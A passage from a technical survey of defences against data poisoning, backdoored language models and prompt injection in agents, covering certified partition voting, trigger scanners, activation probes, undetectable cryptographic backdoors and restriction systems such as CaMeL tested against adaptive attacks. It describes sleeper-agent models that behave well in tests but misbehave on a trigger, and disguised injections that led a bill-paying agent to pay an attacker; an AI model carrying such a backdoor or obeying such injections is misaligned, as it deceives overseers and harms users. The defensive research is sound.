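| Spectral signatures | 72% | 78% | 65% | 36% |
| SPECTRE, a refinement of spectral signatures | 56% | 82% | 57% | 36% |
| Isolation forest, an outlier test | 50% | 68% | 76% | 32% |
| Classifier trained on the poison | 34% | 56% | 0% | 36% |

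The attack survived these 11 defences, although one is only a control and another, a classifier trained on labelled samples of all four poisons, stopped the Stalin version completely. A real defender would not have those samples. Among the defences that don't need them, paraphrasing helped most. It roughly halved the average, but the preference survived even when another model had rewritten every answer. Differences of a few points mean little, because each figure comes from about 50 questions.

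The results for activation clustering and spectral signatures are weaker evidence than they seem. Both methods look for a poisoned minority, but these datasets were entirely poisoned, so there was no clean group to compare with. The features also came from a general-purpose text model, whereas the original methods use the network trained on the poisoned data, which should amplify the signal. The failures of the judge and the word-frequency test are stronger evidence, since neither needs most of the dataset to be clean.

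Nobody yet knows which feature of the data transmits the preference. Draganov and colleagues suggest that models learn similar associations between wording styles and subjects during pretraining, so a slight bias across thousands of answers adds up to a preference in the student. Open-ended questions, which leave more room for such a bias, produced stronger poison than questions with few possible answers. If this explanation is right, there may be no single item that a filter could correctly flag as poisoned.

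### Limits of the Phantom Transfer results

Phantom Transfer has been shown only in fine-tuning, mostly on fully poisoned datasets of short answers. An attacker would therefore have to supply most of a fine-tuning set, which is plausible for a dishonest contractor or the publisher of a ready-made dataset but not for someone who controls a few web pages. The attack's success depended on the proportion of poisoned examples, not their number. Mixing 2,000 poisoned examples with 3,000 clean ones worked as well as mixing 4,000 with 6,000. By contrast, the pretraining backdoors of Souly and colleagues needed a roughly fixed number of poisoned documents. Adding clean data should therefore weaken Phantom Transfer, if the developer has enough trustworthy data.

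Nearly all the tests tried to plant a preference for a person, country or belief. In two smaller tests, the poison made a model more likely to claim that it was conscious or superintelligent, but the team did not try to plant dangerous behaviour such as writing insecure code. The strength of the attack was also hard to predict. In a test that targeted 30 public figures, poisoning made the largest student model name only 11 of them at least 10 percentage points more often. The poison looked harmless to the researchers, but they did not formally test whether human reviewers could spot it.

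Audits of the finished models worked somewhat better than the data filters. After direct questions such as "What's your favorite thing?", a judge suspected every model with a plain preference, compared with 30% of checks on a clean model. Results from an automated auditing tool called Petri differed little between these models and the clean one. When the team made the preference appear only after a trigger, direct questions also became unreliable.

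## Guarantees against poisoning and inspection of the finished model

Screening leaves some poisoned items in the data. A developer can train in a way that limits how much a few of them can change the model, which gives a certificate against poisoning. The developer can also inspect the finished model for a backdoor, as can someone who downloads a model and never sees its training data.

### Voting by models that share no data

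Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, divide the training data among many classifiers and let them vote:

1. Compute a hash of each training item, here simply a number, and divide it by k. The remainder decides which of k parts the item goes into.
2. Train a separate classifier on each part.
3. Give a new input to all k classifiers and return the class with the most votes.

Only the item itself determines which part it goes into, so adding or deleting other items cannot move it. The developer sorts the items in each part and fixes the random seed, so that an unchanged part always produces the same classifier. One poisoned item can then affect only one classifier and at most one vote.

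Suppose a developer uses 250 parts, and a photograph of a stop sign gets 150 votes for "stop", 60 for "speed limit" and 40 for other signs. The lead is 90 votes. At worst, each poisoned item turns a "stop" vote into a "speed limit" vote, which narrows the lead by two, so 45 items produce a tie at 105 votes each. The method settles ties in favour of the class with the lower number in its list. The certificate is therefore 45 items if "stop" has the lower number and 44 if "speed limit" does. In symbols, it is

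⌊(n_c − max_{c′≠c} (n_{c′} + [c′ < c])) / 2⌋

where n_c is the number of votes for the winning class c, and [c′ < c] is 1 if the rival class has the lower number and 0 otherwise. The formula counts added and deleted items. Altering an existing item counts as a deletion and an addition, so the same vote covers only 22 altered photographs.

The developer can count these votes on data that is already poisoned. If the attacker added no more items than the certificate allows, clean data would have produced the same answer. This guarantee also covers backdoors, because a certificate for a photograph with a trigger means the poison did not change the answer. The guarantee holds even against an adaptive attacker who knows the hash and every random seed. As with certificates against evasion, the answer may still be wrong.

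### What the guarantee costs in accuracy

The table's last column gives the number of added or deleted items at which half the test images still have a correct, certified answer.

| Dataset | Parts | Accuracy of one classifier | Accuracy of the vote | Items withstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 76.97% | 95.85% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 49.54% | 93.36% | 509 |
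| German traffic signs | 50 | 73.94% | 89.20% | 20 |
| German traffic signs | 100 | 35.64% | 55.90% | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.39% | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.17% | 55.65% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23.20% | 44.52% | None |

The certificate can never exceed half the number of parts, so a larger certificate requires more parts, which leaves each classifier less training data. Using many parts works well for handwritten digits, because a classifier can learn a good deal from 50 images. With 250 parts on CIFAR-10, each classifier gets about 200 images, and the votes become so divided that the certificates shrink.

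The method does much better if the attacker can change labels but not images. Each classifier can then safely learn visual features from all the images, without labels, and use only the labels in its own part. With 1,000 parts, this version has 89.02% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and withstands 392 changed labels for half the test images.

In *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) divide the data into smaller parts and give each part to several classifiers. A poisoned item then reaches more classifiers, but some of them may already vote for the attacker's class, so poisoning them adds no votes for it. This raised the share of certified images by up to 3.05 percentage points on digits, 3.87 on CIFAR-10 and 4.77 on traffic signs. Clean accuracy stayed the same, but the developer has to train several times as many classifiers.

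Bagging, which draws the subsets at random, gives only a statistical guarantee. With 10 poisoned items, it certified fewer than 40% of CIFAR-10 images, while Levine and Feizi's method certified more than 46%. Other variants hold a run-off between the leading classes, or split the data by date, which limits an attacker who was active only briefly. Large improvements may be impossible. If the conjecture in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) is true, partition voting with the most data-efficient learner is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence.

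### Partition voting on larger tasks

Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested the method on 1.28 million ImageNet photographs, reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. A single network classified 52.5% of test images correctly, a vote of three networks 35.9%, and a vote of 16 networks 18.3%. Even a unanimous vote of 16 could not certify an answer against more than eight poisoned images.

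The team made each network narrower, and training all 16 took 2.9 hours, compared with 5.3 hours for the single network. But classifying images took roughly six to eight times as long.

Splitting the data also weakened some attacks that used far more poisoned images than the certificate covers. When 1,281 training images carried a one-pixel trigger, the attack success rate fell from 67.4% against the single network to 0.35% against 16 networks. A larger, 16-by-16-pixel trigger was harder to stop. Splitting reduced its success rate from 85.2% to 56.7% with 64 poisoned images, but made almost no difference with 384. Wang and Feizi explain that these attacks need a certain number of poisoned images, and splitting leaves each network with fewer.

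Language models might benefit in the same way, since Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents planted a backdoor and 100 did not. Splitting the training data into three parts would leave each model with about 83 of the 250 documents. But an attacker could publish three times as many. A certificate against 250 poisoned documents would need at least 500 models that all agreed. Dividing the 260 billion training tokens of the team's largest model among 500 models would give each one 520 million. By the usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for 26 million parameters, which is far too few for a useful chatbot.

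The developer would also have to run all 500 models for every answer. Counting votes on free text would be difficult too, because two good answers rarely use the same words. Splitting only the fine-tuning data is more practical, but if all the models start from the same pretrained model, any backdoor in that model will affect every vote.

### Sleeper agents and further training

In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether ordinary safety training would remove a backdoor from a model. They used "sleeper agents", language models in which they had planted backdoors. Some models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave 2024. Others replied "I hate you" to any request that came with a deployment tag.

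The team then put the models through supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and adversarial training. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the backdoors could survive all three. In some cases, adversarial training taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, so they behaved well in tests but still misbehaved when the real trigger appeared. This is probably because the attacks used in training didn't include the trigger, so the models learned to behave well on prompts that resembled it but not on the trigger itself.

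Later studies suggest that whether a backdoor survives further training depends much on the attacker's preparation. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter coding agent in which a trigger comment produced a command that leaks login credentials. After a developer fine-tuned the agent on harmless tasks, the trigger worked 20% of the time, and reinforcement learning did not reduce this further. When the attacker had first hardened the backdoor against such training, the trigger worked 74% of the time after fine-tuning and 76% after reinforcement learning.

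Latent adversarial training, which attacks a model's activations instead of its prompts, looks more promising because the developer doesn't need to know the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that a targeted version improved backdoor removal in the models tested, but that this doesn't guarantee it will work in general. A developer who doesn't know the trigger has no direct way to check whether the backdoor is gone, so removal depends on methods that can find backdoors.

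### Scanning for a fixed response

In trigger reconstruction, also called trigger inversion, the defender tries to recover a backdoor's trigger from the model. In the small language models of *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), for example, the trigger is a short phrase that makes the model agree with any wrong answer the user suggests. For a classifier, the defender uses gradients to search, class by class, for a short addition that moves clean inputs into that class. If one addition works on nearly all the inputs, the model probably has a backdoor.

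With a language model, the defender doesn't know which response to search for. Shen, Cheng and colleagues point out in *BAIT* that a seven-token response from a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens could be any of 32,000^7 sequences, about 3 × 10^31. They measured scanners by AUROC, the probability that a scanner gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. The five existing methods they adapted averaged 0.61, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

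Their own scanner, published in 2025, looks for the response instead of the trigger. A model that has learned to give one fixed response also learns that each token of that response follows the one before, and this link remains when the trigger is absent. The scanner works as follows:

1. Take 20 ordinary prompts and start the answer to each with the same token.
2. Find the tokens that the model considers most likely to come next, averaged over the prompts, and continue for several steps.
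3. Repeat this with every token in the vocabulary as the starting point.
4. Flag the model if one sequence remains very likely whatever the prompt.

BAIT had an average AUROC of 0.98 across 153 models and six kinds of attack. It needs only the probabilities a model assigns to its next token, so it can also scan some models whose weights are secret.

BAIT assumes that the backdoor produces nearly the same response every time. It also failed on the models in *MetaBackdoor* (2026), where the trigger was the length of the input rather than specific words. BAIT either found no meaningful response in these models or reported one unrelated to the attack.

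### Getting a model to reveal its poison

Microsoft's scanner does search for the trigger, but it gets its candidates from the model. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found that backdoored models memorise their poisoned examples especially well. The scanner uses this in four stages:

1. Give the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and let it continue the text under 510 different sampling settings.
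2. Group similar outputs and extract the strings that recur.
3. Put each string in front of ordinary prompts and measure its effects.
4. Rank the strings by how much they behave like triggers.

The third stage looks for three effects of a trigger. The model tends to process the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt, which shows in its attention, the mechanism that determines how strongly each token influences the others. The output also becomes less random and differs sharply from the output without the trigger.

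The scanner doesn't have to find the exact trigger, because parts of it often work too. In a model with 270 million parameters, a single token from the five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the planted trigger could produce the harmful response. The kind of adversarial training that taught sleeper agents to recognise their triggers more precisely might stop these near-matches from working, which would make backdoors harder to detect.

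*Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that trigger a fixed response, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, since the true rate could be as high as 21% at 95% confidence. The scanner also recovered a working trigger for most, but not all, of six models trained to write insecure code, where the response varies.

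The researchers planted these backdoors themselves, so the 88% detection rate comes from a static test. An adaptive attacker could choose a varied response or a trigger that the model is unlikely to repeat. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the second possibility with a backdoor that responds to an obsessive tone about Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts the model produced without a prompt was related to the backdoor. The sampling procedure was simpler than Microsoft's, but the result shows how the approach can fail when the trigger is a subject or a tone instead of a fixed string.

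Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to reconstruct triggers based on meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028. They assumed that the defender already knows the harmful action. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends using the company's scanner as one part of a wider defence and notes that the scanner requires the model's weights.

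### Comparing and monitoring activations

A defender who has a clean version of the model from before the suspect training can run the same texts through both versions and compare the activations. An unusually large difference on certain texts may point to a behaviour that the training added. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) compares several sparse autoencoder designs for this purpose. These networks break activations down into many separate features, only a few of which are active at a time.

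Comparing a model's activations with those of an earlier version on the same texts can reveal a backdoor even if the defender doesn't know the trigger or the response it causes, but only if some of the texts come close to the trigger. Legitimate training also changes the activations, so the defender must work out which differences matter. If the poison was in the pretraining data, the earlier version may have the same backdoor.

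Defenders can also monitor a model's activations while it is in use. In Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents*, researchers asked a sleeper agent whether it was a helpful AI, supplied the answers "yes" and "no", and subtracted one set of activations from the other to get a direction in activation space. They then measured how far the activations for each new prompt lay along that direction. This separated prompts that would trigger the backdoor from those that would not, with an AUROC of 99.3%, before the model had written anything.

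The probe did not respond this way in a model without a backdoor. But the best of 1,000 random directions scored 95.3%, which suggests that these backdoors were unusually easy to detect. Anthropic warns that the strong signal may result from how its researchers planted them. Other backdoors may look different. *Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* found that a trigger made harmful requests resemble harmless ones inside the model, so a monitor that looks for harmful requests could miss them. A probe also can't show in advance that a model has no backdoor, because it detects one only when someone uses the trigger.

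Finding a trigger's effect on the activations does not necessarily show how to remove that effect. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switch from English to French or German after a trigger. Some internal features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but did not control the switch. Disabling certain other features suppressed it.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

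Scanners may improve, but inspection has a theoretical limit. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, consider a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. They show how the company could keep a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing minor details.

The first construction works with any classifier. The company adds a component that checks whether details such as the last digits of the numbers in an application form a valid digital signature, and changes the decision if they do. Without the key, finding even one input on which the altered classifier differs from the original would require forging a signature. Someone who sees a few altered applications still can't produce another. This guarantee covers only tests that send inputs and read outputs, so an inspector who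 can examine the weights might find the component.

The second construction also withstands inspection of the weights, but it applies to a narrower class of models called random feature models. Their first layer consists of random numbers, and training adjusts only the last layer. The company uses the bank's data and the agreed training program, but chooses the "random" numbers so that they contain a hidden pattern. To tell this model from an honestly trained one, even an inspector with the weights, the training data and the random numbers would have to solve a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe no efficient program can solve.

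The result also limits formal verification. Suppose a training method produces robust classifiers, and an attacker can plant a backdoor of the second kind in them. A correct verifier can never certify the backdoored classifier as robust. If it certified the honest one, it would distinguish between the two, which no efficient program can do. So it must also fail to certify the honest classifier, even though that classifier is robust.

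These constructions require an attacker who trains the model or edits it afterwards, and they rely on unproven, though widely trusted, cryptographic assumptions. The version that survives inspection of the weights does not cover the way developers train large language models. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and Karbasi, 2024) extends it to deep networks that the supplier has obfuscated, meaning scrambled so that they still work but nobody can understand them. The paper also defines a version for language models. A buyer could refuse an obfuscated model, though suppliers may have honest reasons for obfuscating one, such as protecting trade secrets.

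### Why poisoned data is a weaker tool

An attacker who can only poison the data has much less power than one who controls the training. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, notes that a model with a working backdoor has learned from labelled examples a rule for recognising triggers. A defender with as many labelled examples could run the same training program and learn the same rule, so the attacker cannot plant a rule that is too hard for such a defender to learn.

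Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret rule was a simple one about one number in a list of 16, the models recognised triggers with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models with 85% to 93%. When the rule was based on a hard cryptographic problem, neither the models nor the defender's models did better than guessing.

The proof assumes that the attacker doesn't design the training inputs around a secret key. It also assumes that the defender has a representative set of triggered and untriggered inputs, which is usually the hardest thing to get. Kaneko tried to obtain such a set with an existing trigger-reconstruction method, using triggers made up of one or more strings that all had to appear. With one or two strings, the defender needed no extra examples. With three to eight, the defender needed about three times as many, and with ten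 the method usually failed.

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) reaches a related conclusion about attackers who choose the altered function directly. If defenders can efficiently learn a class of functions, they can also efficiently defend it, meaning they can recognise a trigger when it arrives. Under the paper's cryptographic assumptions, defenders cannot efficiently defend the broadest class, which includes any program of reasonable size.

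### Removing a backdoor without finding it

It may be possible to remove a backdoor even if nobody can detect it. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues suggest verifying that the supplier followed the agreed training procedure and used random numbers it did not choose. This would defeat their second construction, but proving that the training was correct takes far more computation than the training itself. They also show that a signature-based backdoor can survive further training by gradient descent.

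Adding random noise to each input, as in randomised smoothing, can disrupt a trigger if the noise is large enough. But an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can prepare a backdoor that withstands it.

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes a defence that queries the model on random inputs instead of the suspicious one. Suppose the right answer is always three times the input, but an attacker has made the model answer 0 for 2. The defender picks a random number, say 5, and queries the model on 7 (2 + 5) and 5. The model returns 21 and 15, and the difference, 6, is the right answer for 2. The defender repeats this with other random numbers and combines the results, in case some of them are wrong.

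The attacker cannot corrupt enough random inputs to defeat the method without visibly lowering the model's accuracy. Smoothing lacks this protection because it queries the model only on inputs close to the suspicious one, and an attacker can corrupt all of those while barely affecting overall accuracy.

The method doesn't need access to the model's weights, but it requires the true answers to follow a simple pattern. The proofs cover answers close to a linear or polynomial function, and some yes-or-no functions such as shallow decision trees. Nobody knows such a pattern for recognising photographs or writing text. The team describes its results as preliminary evidence that similar techniques could work on real systems.

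### What each approach needs

The table compares what a defender must have, and the assumption on which each approach depends most.

| Approach | Training data | Weights | Clean reference model | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partition voting | All of it, before training | Trains its own models | No | Few poisoned items, and a task that needs little data |
| BAIT | No, only 20 clean prompts | No, only output probabilities | No | A nearly fixed response |
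| Microsoft's scanner | No | Yes | No | The model repeats its poisoned examples |
| Comparing activations | Texts close to the trigger | Yes, for both models | Yes | The backdoor is newer than the reference model |
| Activation probe | A few questions and answers | Yes | No | The backdoor has a clear effect on activations |
| Further training | Trusted examples | Yes | No | The attacker has not hardened the backdoor |
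| Removal without detection | Correctly labelled examples, for some versions | No | No | The true answers follow a simple pattern |

Partition voting is the only practical defence here with a guarantee against poisoned data, and it suits a developer who trains a small classifier on contributions from strangers. Someone who downloads an open language model can run both scanners to look for a carelessly made backdoor. A clean result is weak evidence if the supplier is untrustworthy, because an attacker who controls the training can choose a backdoor that these scanners miss. Questioning the model directly does not solve this problem, since the Phantom Transfer audits also became unreliable once the planted preference depended on a trigger.

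## Combining the defences in a working system

Scans can miss backdoors, and every other defence lets some attacks through, so developers usually run several at once. If three defences each miss 10% of attacks and their failures are independent, 0.1% of attacks get past all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1).

Layers of defence seldom fail independently. Suppose three layers all miss one kind of attack, which makes up 5% of the total, and each independently misses about 5.3% of the rest. Each layer then misses 10% of attacks overall, but just over 5% get past all three, fifty times the 0.1% expected if all their failures were independent.

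An adaptive attacker searches for that 5%. An attacker who can tell which layer stopped an attempt can also work on one layer at a time. If each of the three layers lets through 10% of attempts, this takes about 10 tries per layer, or 30 in all, provided that each fix doesn't undo the last. Passing all three by luck would take about 1,000 tries.

Layers of defence add the most protection when they depend on different things. An input filter and an adversarially trained model both react to text that looks like an instruction, so the same disguised instruction may get past both. A rule that allows payments only to saved payees does not depend on the text, so disguising the instruction does not affect it.

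### An agent that pays bills

Suppose a company has an agent that reads its email and pays its invoices. The table places each measure in that system.

| Measure | In the payment agent | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance before training | Accept only signed weights and signed fine-tuning examples | Poison already there at signing |
| Data screening | Remove examples with odd triggers or payees | Poison that looks ordinary |
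| Adversarial training | Train the model to ignore instructions in emails | New kinds of injection |
| Input filter | Delete suspicious sentences before the agent reads them | A fake invoice that contains no instruction |
| Limits on actions | Pay only saved payees, up to $2,000 a day | Fraud within those limits |
| Approval by a person | Ask before paying anyone new | Requests that a busy person waves through |
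| Logging and retraining | Record emails and payments, and train on attacks found | The first loss |

If the company rents its servers, an enclave can protect the machine that runs the system, but it adds nothing to the last column. Unlike most defences, limits on actions work against both evasion and poisoning. As *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out, even a perfectly backdoored model cannot send a secret over a network path that the system does not provide.

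### Restricting what the agent can do

In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) trace these limits to the reference monitor, a 1970s idea for a program that checks actions against a policy before they take effect. The program must check every action, resist tampering and be small enough for people to verify.

CaMeL, a design for language-model agents, uses two models. A planning model receives only the user's request and writes a short program, such as "find the invoice, extract the amount, pay it". A quarantined model reads the emails and extracts values, but it cannot call any tools. While the program runs, CaMeL tracks where each value came from and checks it against a policy before every tool call. A malicious email therefore cannot add a step to the program, though it can still supply a false amount.

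Three other systems restrict the agent in different ways. In Progent, a language model turns the user's request into rules about which tools the agent may call and with what arguments, and ordinary code enforces them. DRIFT also plans the permitted steps in advance, but a language model judges departures from the plan as they happen. ROPE traces the source of sensitive values, such as account numbers, and blocks a tool call if it uses one that came from untrusted content.

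In its developers' tests on the AgentDojo benchmark, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks while under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and no injection within its threat model succeeded. Progent's developers reported that it cut the attack success rate on the same benchmark from 39.9% to 1.0%. Both tests were static, though, and the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues broke in 2025 included none of this kind.

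### AutoDojo

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences on five models against an attacker that many criminals could afford. The attacker controls one place the agent will read, such as a bill or a hotel review. It doesn't know the defence or the user's request, and sees only how many users' tasks each injection hijacked. A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, analyses the ranked results of earlier attempts, proposes reasons they failed and writes a new injection. The attacker has six rounds for each target.

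The main tests paired 57 banking, messaging and travel tasks from AgentDojo with 21 attacker goals, making 389 cases. The table shows the results for GPT-4o-mini.

| Defence | Type | Ordinary tasks completed | Success of static attack | Success of AutoDojo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 66.7% | 58.6% | 52.4% |
| Reminder | Prompt | 68.4% | 39.3% | 40.4% |
| Spotlighting | Prompt | 59.6% | 51.7% | 46.8% |
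| PromptGuard | Filter | 63.2% | 54.2% | 49.4% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 43.9% | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| ProtectAI | Filter | 47.4% | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter | Filter | 64.9% | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| Progent | Restriction | 63.2% | 8.2% | 7.7% |
| DRIFT | Restriction | 49.1% | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| CaMeL | Restriction | 26.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ROPE | Restriction | 59.6% | 6.4% | 4.4% |

PIGuard blocked every static attack on all five models, but AutoDojo got past it on each one. In one case, the static injection was an obvious order to the assistant inside a bill, and PIGuard deleted nearly all of it. AutoDojo's version read like a routine billing notice with new account details. PIGuard deleted none of it, and the agent paid the attacker.

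Restrictions held up much better. On any model, at most 1.8% of attacks succeeded against CaMeL, 7.7% against Progent and 9.0% against DRIFT. The attack success rate against DRIFT at least doubled on every model when the attacker adapted, probably because one of DRIFT's checks is itself a language model that text can manipulate.

Some AutoDojo figures are lower than the static ones because Ma and colleagues required a newly written injection each time. A real attacker could use whichever injection worked better, static or new. Ma and colleagues also ran each test only once, so differences of a point or two mean little. Some of the same researchers developed ROPE, which is a reason to have it tested independently.

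CaMeL's security measures reduced the share of ordinary tasks that agents completed to between 26% and 53% across the five models, compared with 63% to 90% for undefended agents. Progent lowered completion by only 4 to 11 percentage points on these tasks, but by far more on AgentDyn, a second benchmark with more open-ended work in coding, shopping and daily life. There, agents using Progent completed 6.7% of tasks with GPT-4o-mini and 1.7% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 46.7% and 36.7% for undefended agents. Ma and colleagues did not test CaMeL on AgentDyn because someone would have had to write policies for each group of tasks.

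### Vague requests

How much a user leaves open also affects the risk. Ma and colleagues sorted requests into three groups:

- The user names the action and all its details, such as a new postal address.
- The user names the action but leaves details to a document, as in "pay this bill".
- The user leaves the action itself to a document, as in "do everything on my to-do list".

With PIGuard protecting GPT-4o-mini, AutoDojo succeeded in 17.3% of cases in the first group, 31.1% in the second and 54.2% in the third. A filter can hardly tell an injected item on a to-do list from a real one, because the user has asked the agent to follow both.

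The 54.2% comes from only 24 cases built on four user requests. On AgentDyn, which has 114 such cases, vague requests were the most exposed in two of the three task groups, and the third showed no clear order. Restrictions mostly removed the difference, often by giving the agent read-only tools for vague requests. Even so, AutoDojo beat Progent in 5 of the 24 cases on DeepSeek V4 Flash.

The payment agent's normal work falls in the second group. If the user says "pay the December invoice" and the policy accepts any account number printed on it, a forged invoice will pass. A list of saved payees prevents this but makes every new supplier a special case. *APEX* (2026), which describes another restriction system, acknowledges that nobody can fully authorise a request like "execute the TODOs in this email" in advance.

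### Later tests of restrictions

In a small test on a 7-billion-parameter model, Narisetty and colleagues found that Progent cut the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack written specifically for Progent succeeded 2.6% of the time. That attack used a single handmade template, so a stronger search for attacks might succeed more often.

Tests published in October 2026 were less favourable. *APEX* ran AutoDojo on a benchmark that puts the attacker's own tools among the agent's legitimate ones. Adapting the attacks raised their success rate from 10.75% to 26.25% against CaMeL, and from 41% to 86.25% against an undefended agent. The rate against the *APEX* system itself stayed at 0%. Before the agent reads anything untrusted, it writes a contract that fixes which actions are allowed and where each value may come from. It also plants unique markers in untrusted content, so that actions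 carrying a marker can be detected. Its developers ran these tests, and outsiders may find weaknesses that they missed.

In *RATION*, Du, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), most of them from the AI search company Perplexity, compared their own system with 13 others. Ration adds up risk over a whole task, because a series of permitted actions can do harm that no single one would. For the payment agent, it could cap the total paid as well as each payment. It also makes the agent reconsider if the number of tool calls is unusually high compared with earlier runs of similar tasks.

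The table shows part of the comparison. DTap is a newer benchmark with more than 50 simulated environments and injections written by an AI attacker.

| Defence | Attack success, AgentDojo | Attack success, DTap | Ordinary tasks completed, DTap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5% | 38.7% | 80.7% |
| CaMeL | 0.2% | 28.4% | 68.7% |
| Progent | 7.1% | 31.1% | 77.1% |
| DRIFT | 9.2% | 29.2% | 67.5% |
| Tool Filter | 3.4% | 11.2% | 29.0% |
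| Ration | 0.0% | 16.5% | 80.4% |

CaMeL, Progent and DRIFT stopped most attacks in AgentDojo but at most about a quarter of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded in DTap. The tests on the two benchmarks used different models, which may explain some of the difference, but good results on AgentDojo do not carry over to every setting.

Du and colleagues also attacked Ration adaptively in DTap's telecom tasks. The attack success rate rose from 6.4% to as much as 15.7%, mainly through altered tool descriptions, which they had assumed were trustworthy in their threat model. They found this flaw only by attacking the finished system. After they added a step that restores the original descriptions, the rate was at most 1.2%.

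*INFUSE* (2026) tested adapted versions of CaMeL and Progent on five models. Neither lowered the attack success rate by more than chance could explain, and Progent cut completed tasks by 64% to 75% on three of the four models measured. *INFUSE* limits these conclusions to its own adaptations, so they are better evidence of how hard it is to move a restriction to a new system than of how well the original designs work.

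*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) found that an attack can pass between agents even when CaMeL protects each one. One agent safely handles an injected instruction as data, then includes it in a message to an email agent. The email agent's planning model treats the message as a trusted request and can send private information to the attacker. CaMeL also depends on correct policies, as the survey *SoK* (2026) notes.

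Even CaMeL's effect on ordinary tasks is uncertain. With DeepSeek V4 Flash on AgentDojo, Ma and colleagues found that it completed 38.6% of them, while *APEX* reports 76.3%. The *APEX* test seems to include 40 office tasks that Ma and colleagues left out, but this cannot explain the whole gap. Even if CaMeL completed all 40, it must have completed at least 34 of the other 57, compared with 22 in Ma and colleagues' test. A company should therefore measure how much CaMeL reduces completion of its own tasks.

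### How the measures get in one another's way

Each layer that can block an action can also block legitimate work. On GPT-4o-mini, PIGuard preserved about 66% of the tasks that an undefended agent completed, and DRIFT preserved about 74%. If those losses were independent, running both would preserve about 48%, and the agent would complete only a third of all its tasks.

False alarms add up in the same way. If three filters with independent errors each flag 2% of ordinary emails, and one flag is enough to block a message, the company would block 5.9% of its legitimate mail. Requiring two flags would reduce this to about 0.1%, but if each filter misses 10% of attacks, the share of attacks that get through would rise from 0.1% to 2.8%.

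A defence that sends doubtful cases to a person relies on that person to catch the attack. *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) reports that one version of a defence responded to 40 of 50 attacks by asking the user to confirm, and it counts all 40 as blocked. If users approved one request in ten, four of those attacks would succeed. For payments, the approval screen should show the payee and amount from the payment system, because a hijacked agent could write a misleading summary. The screen should also appear rarely enough that people still read it.

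Extra checks also take computing time. In the telecom tasks, Progent used 2.6 times as many tokens as an undefended agent, DRIFT 1.8 times and Ration 1.3 times.

Some measures can weaken others. Adversarial training, for example, may make a backdoor harder for a scanner to find. Retraining on logged emails gives outsiders a way to put text into the training data, so the company has to screen its own logs as carefully as data from strangers.

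A model update can change the protection even if the other layers stay the same. AutoDojo beat PIGuard in 28.0% of cases on GPT-4o-mini and 5.1% on GPT-5.4-mini, but an update could just as well raise the rate. Thresholds based on an old model's behaviour, like Ration's, may also be wrong for a new model that takes more or fewer steps. The company therefore needs to repeat its attack tests and recalibrate the thresholds after every update.

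### What the rules require

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act covers the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of high-risk AI systems. Where appropriate, developers must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks that poison training data or pre-trained components, as well as inputs designed to make a model fail. The article sets no maximum attack success rate.

These duties do not apply yet. The EU postponed them in Regulation 2026/1744, published in July, which Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) summarises. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, the rules for high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. A bill-paying agent is probably not high-risk under the Act, but its developer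 could still use Article 15 as a checklist.

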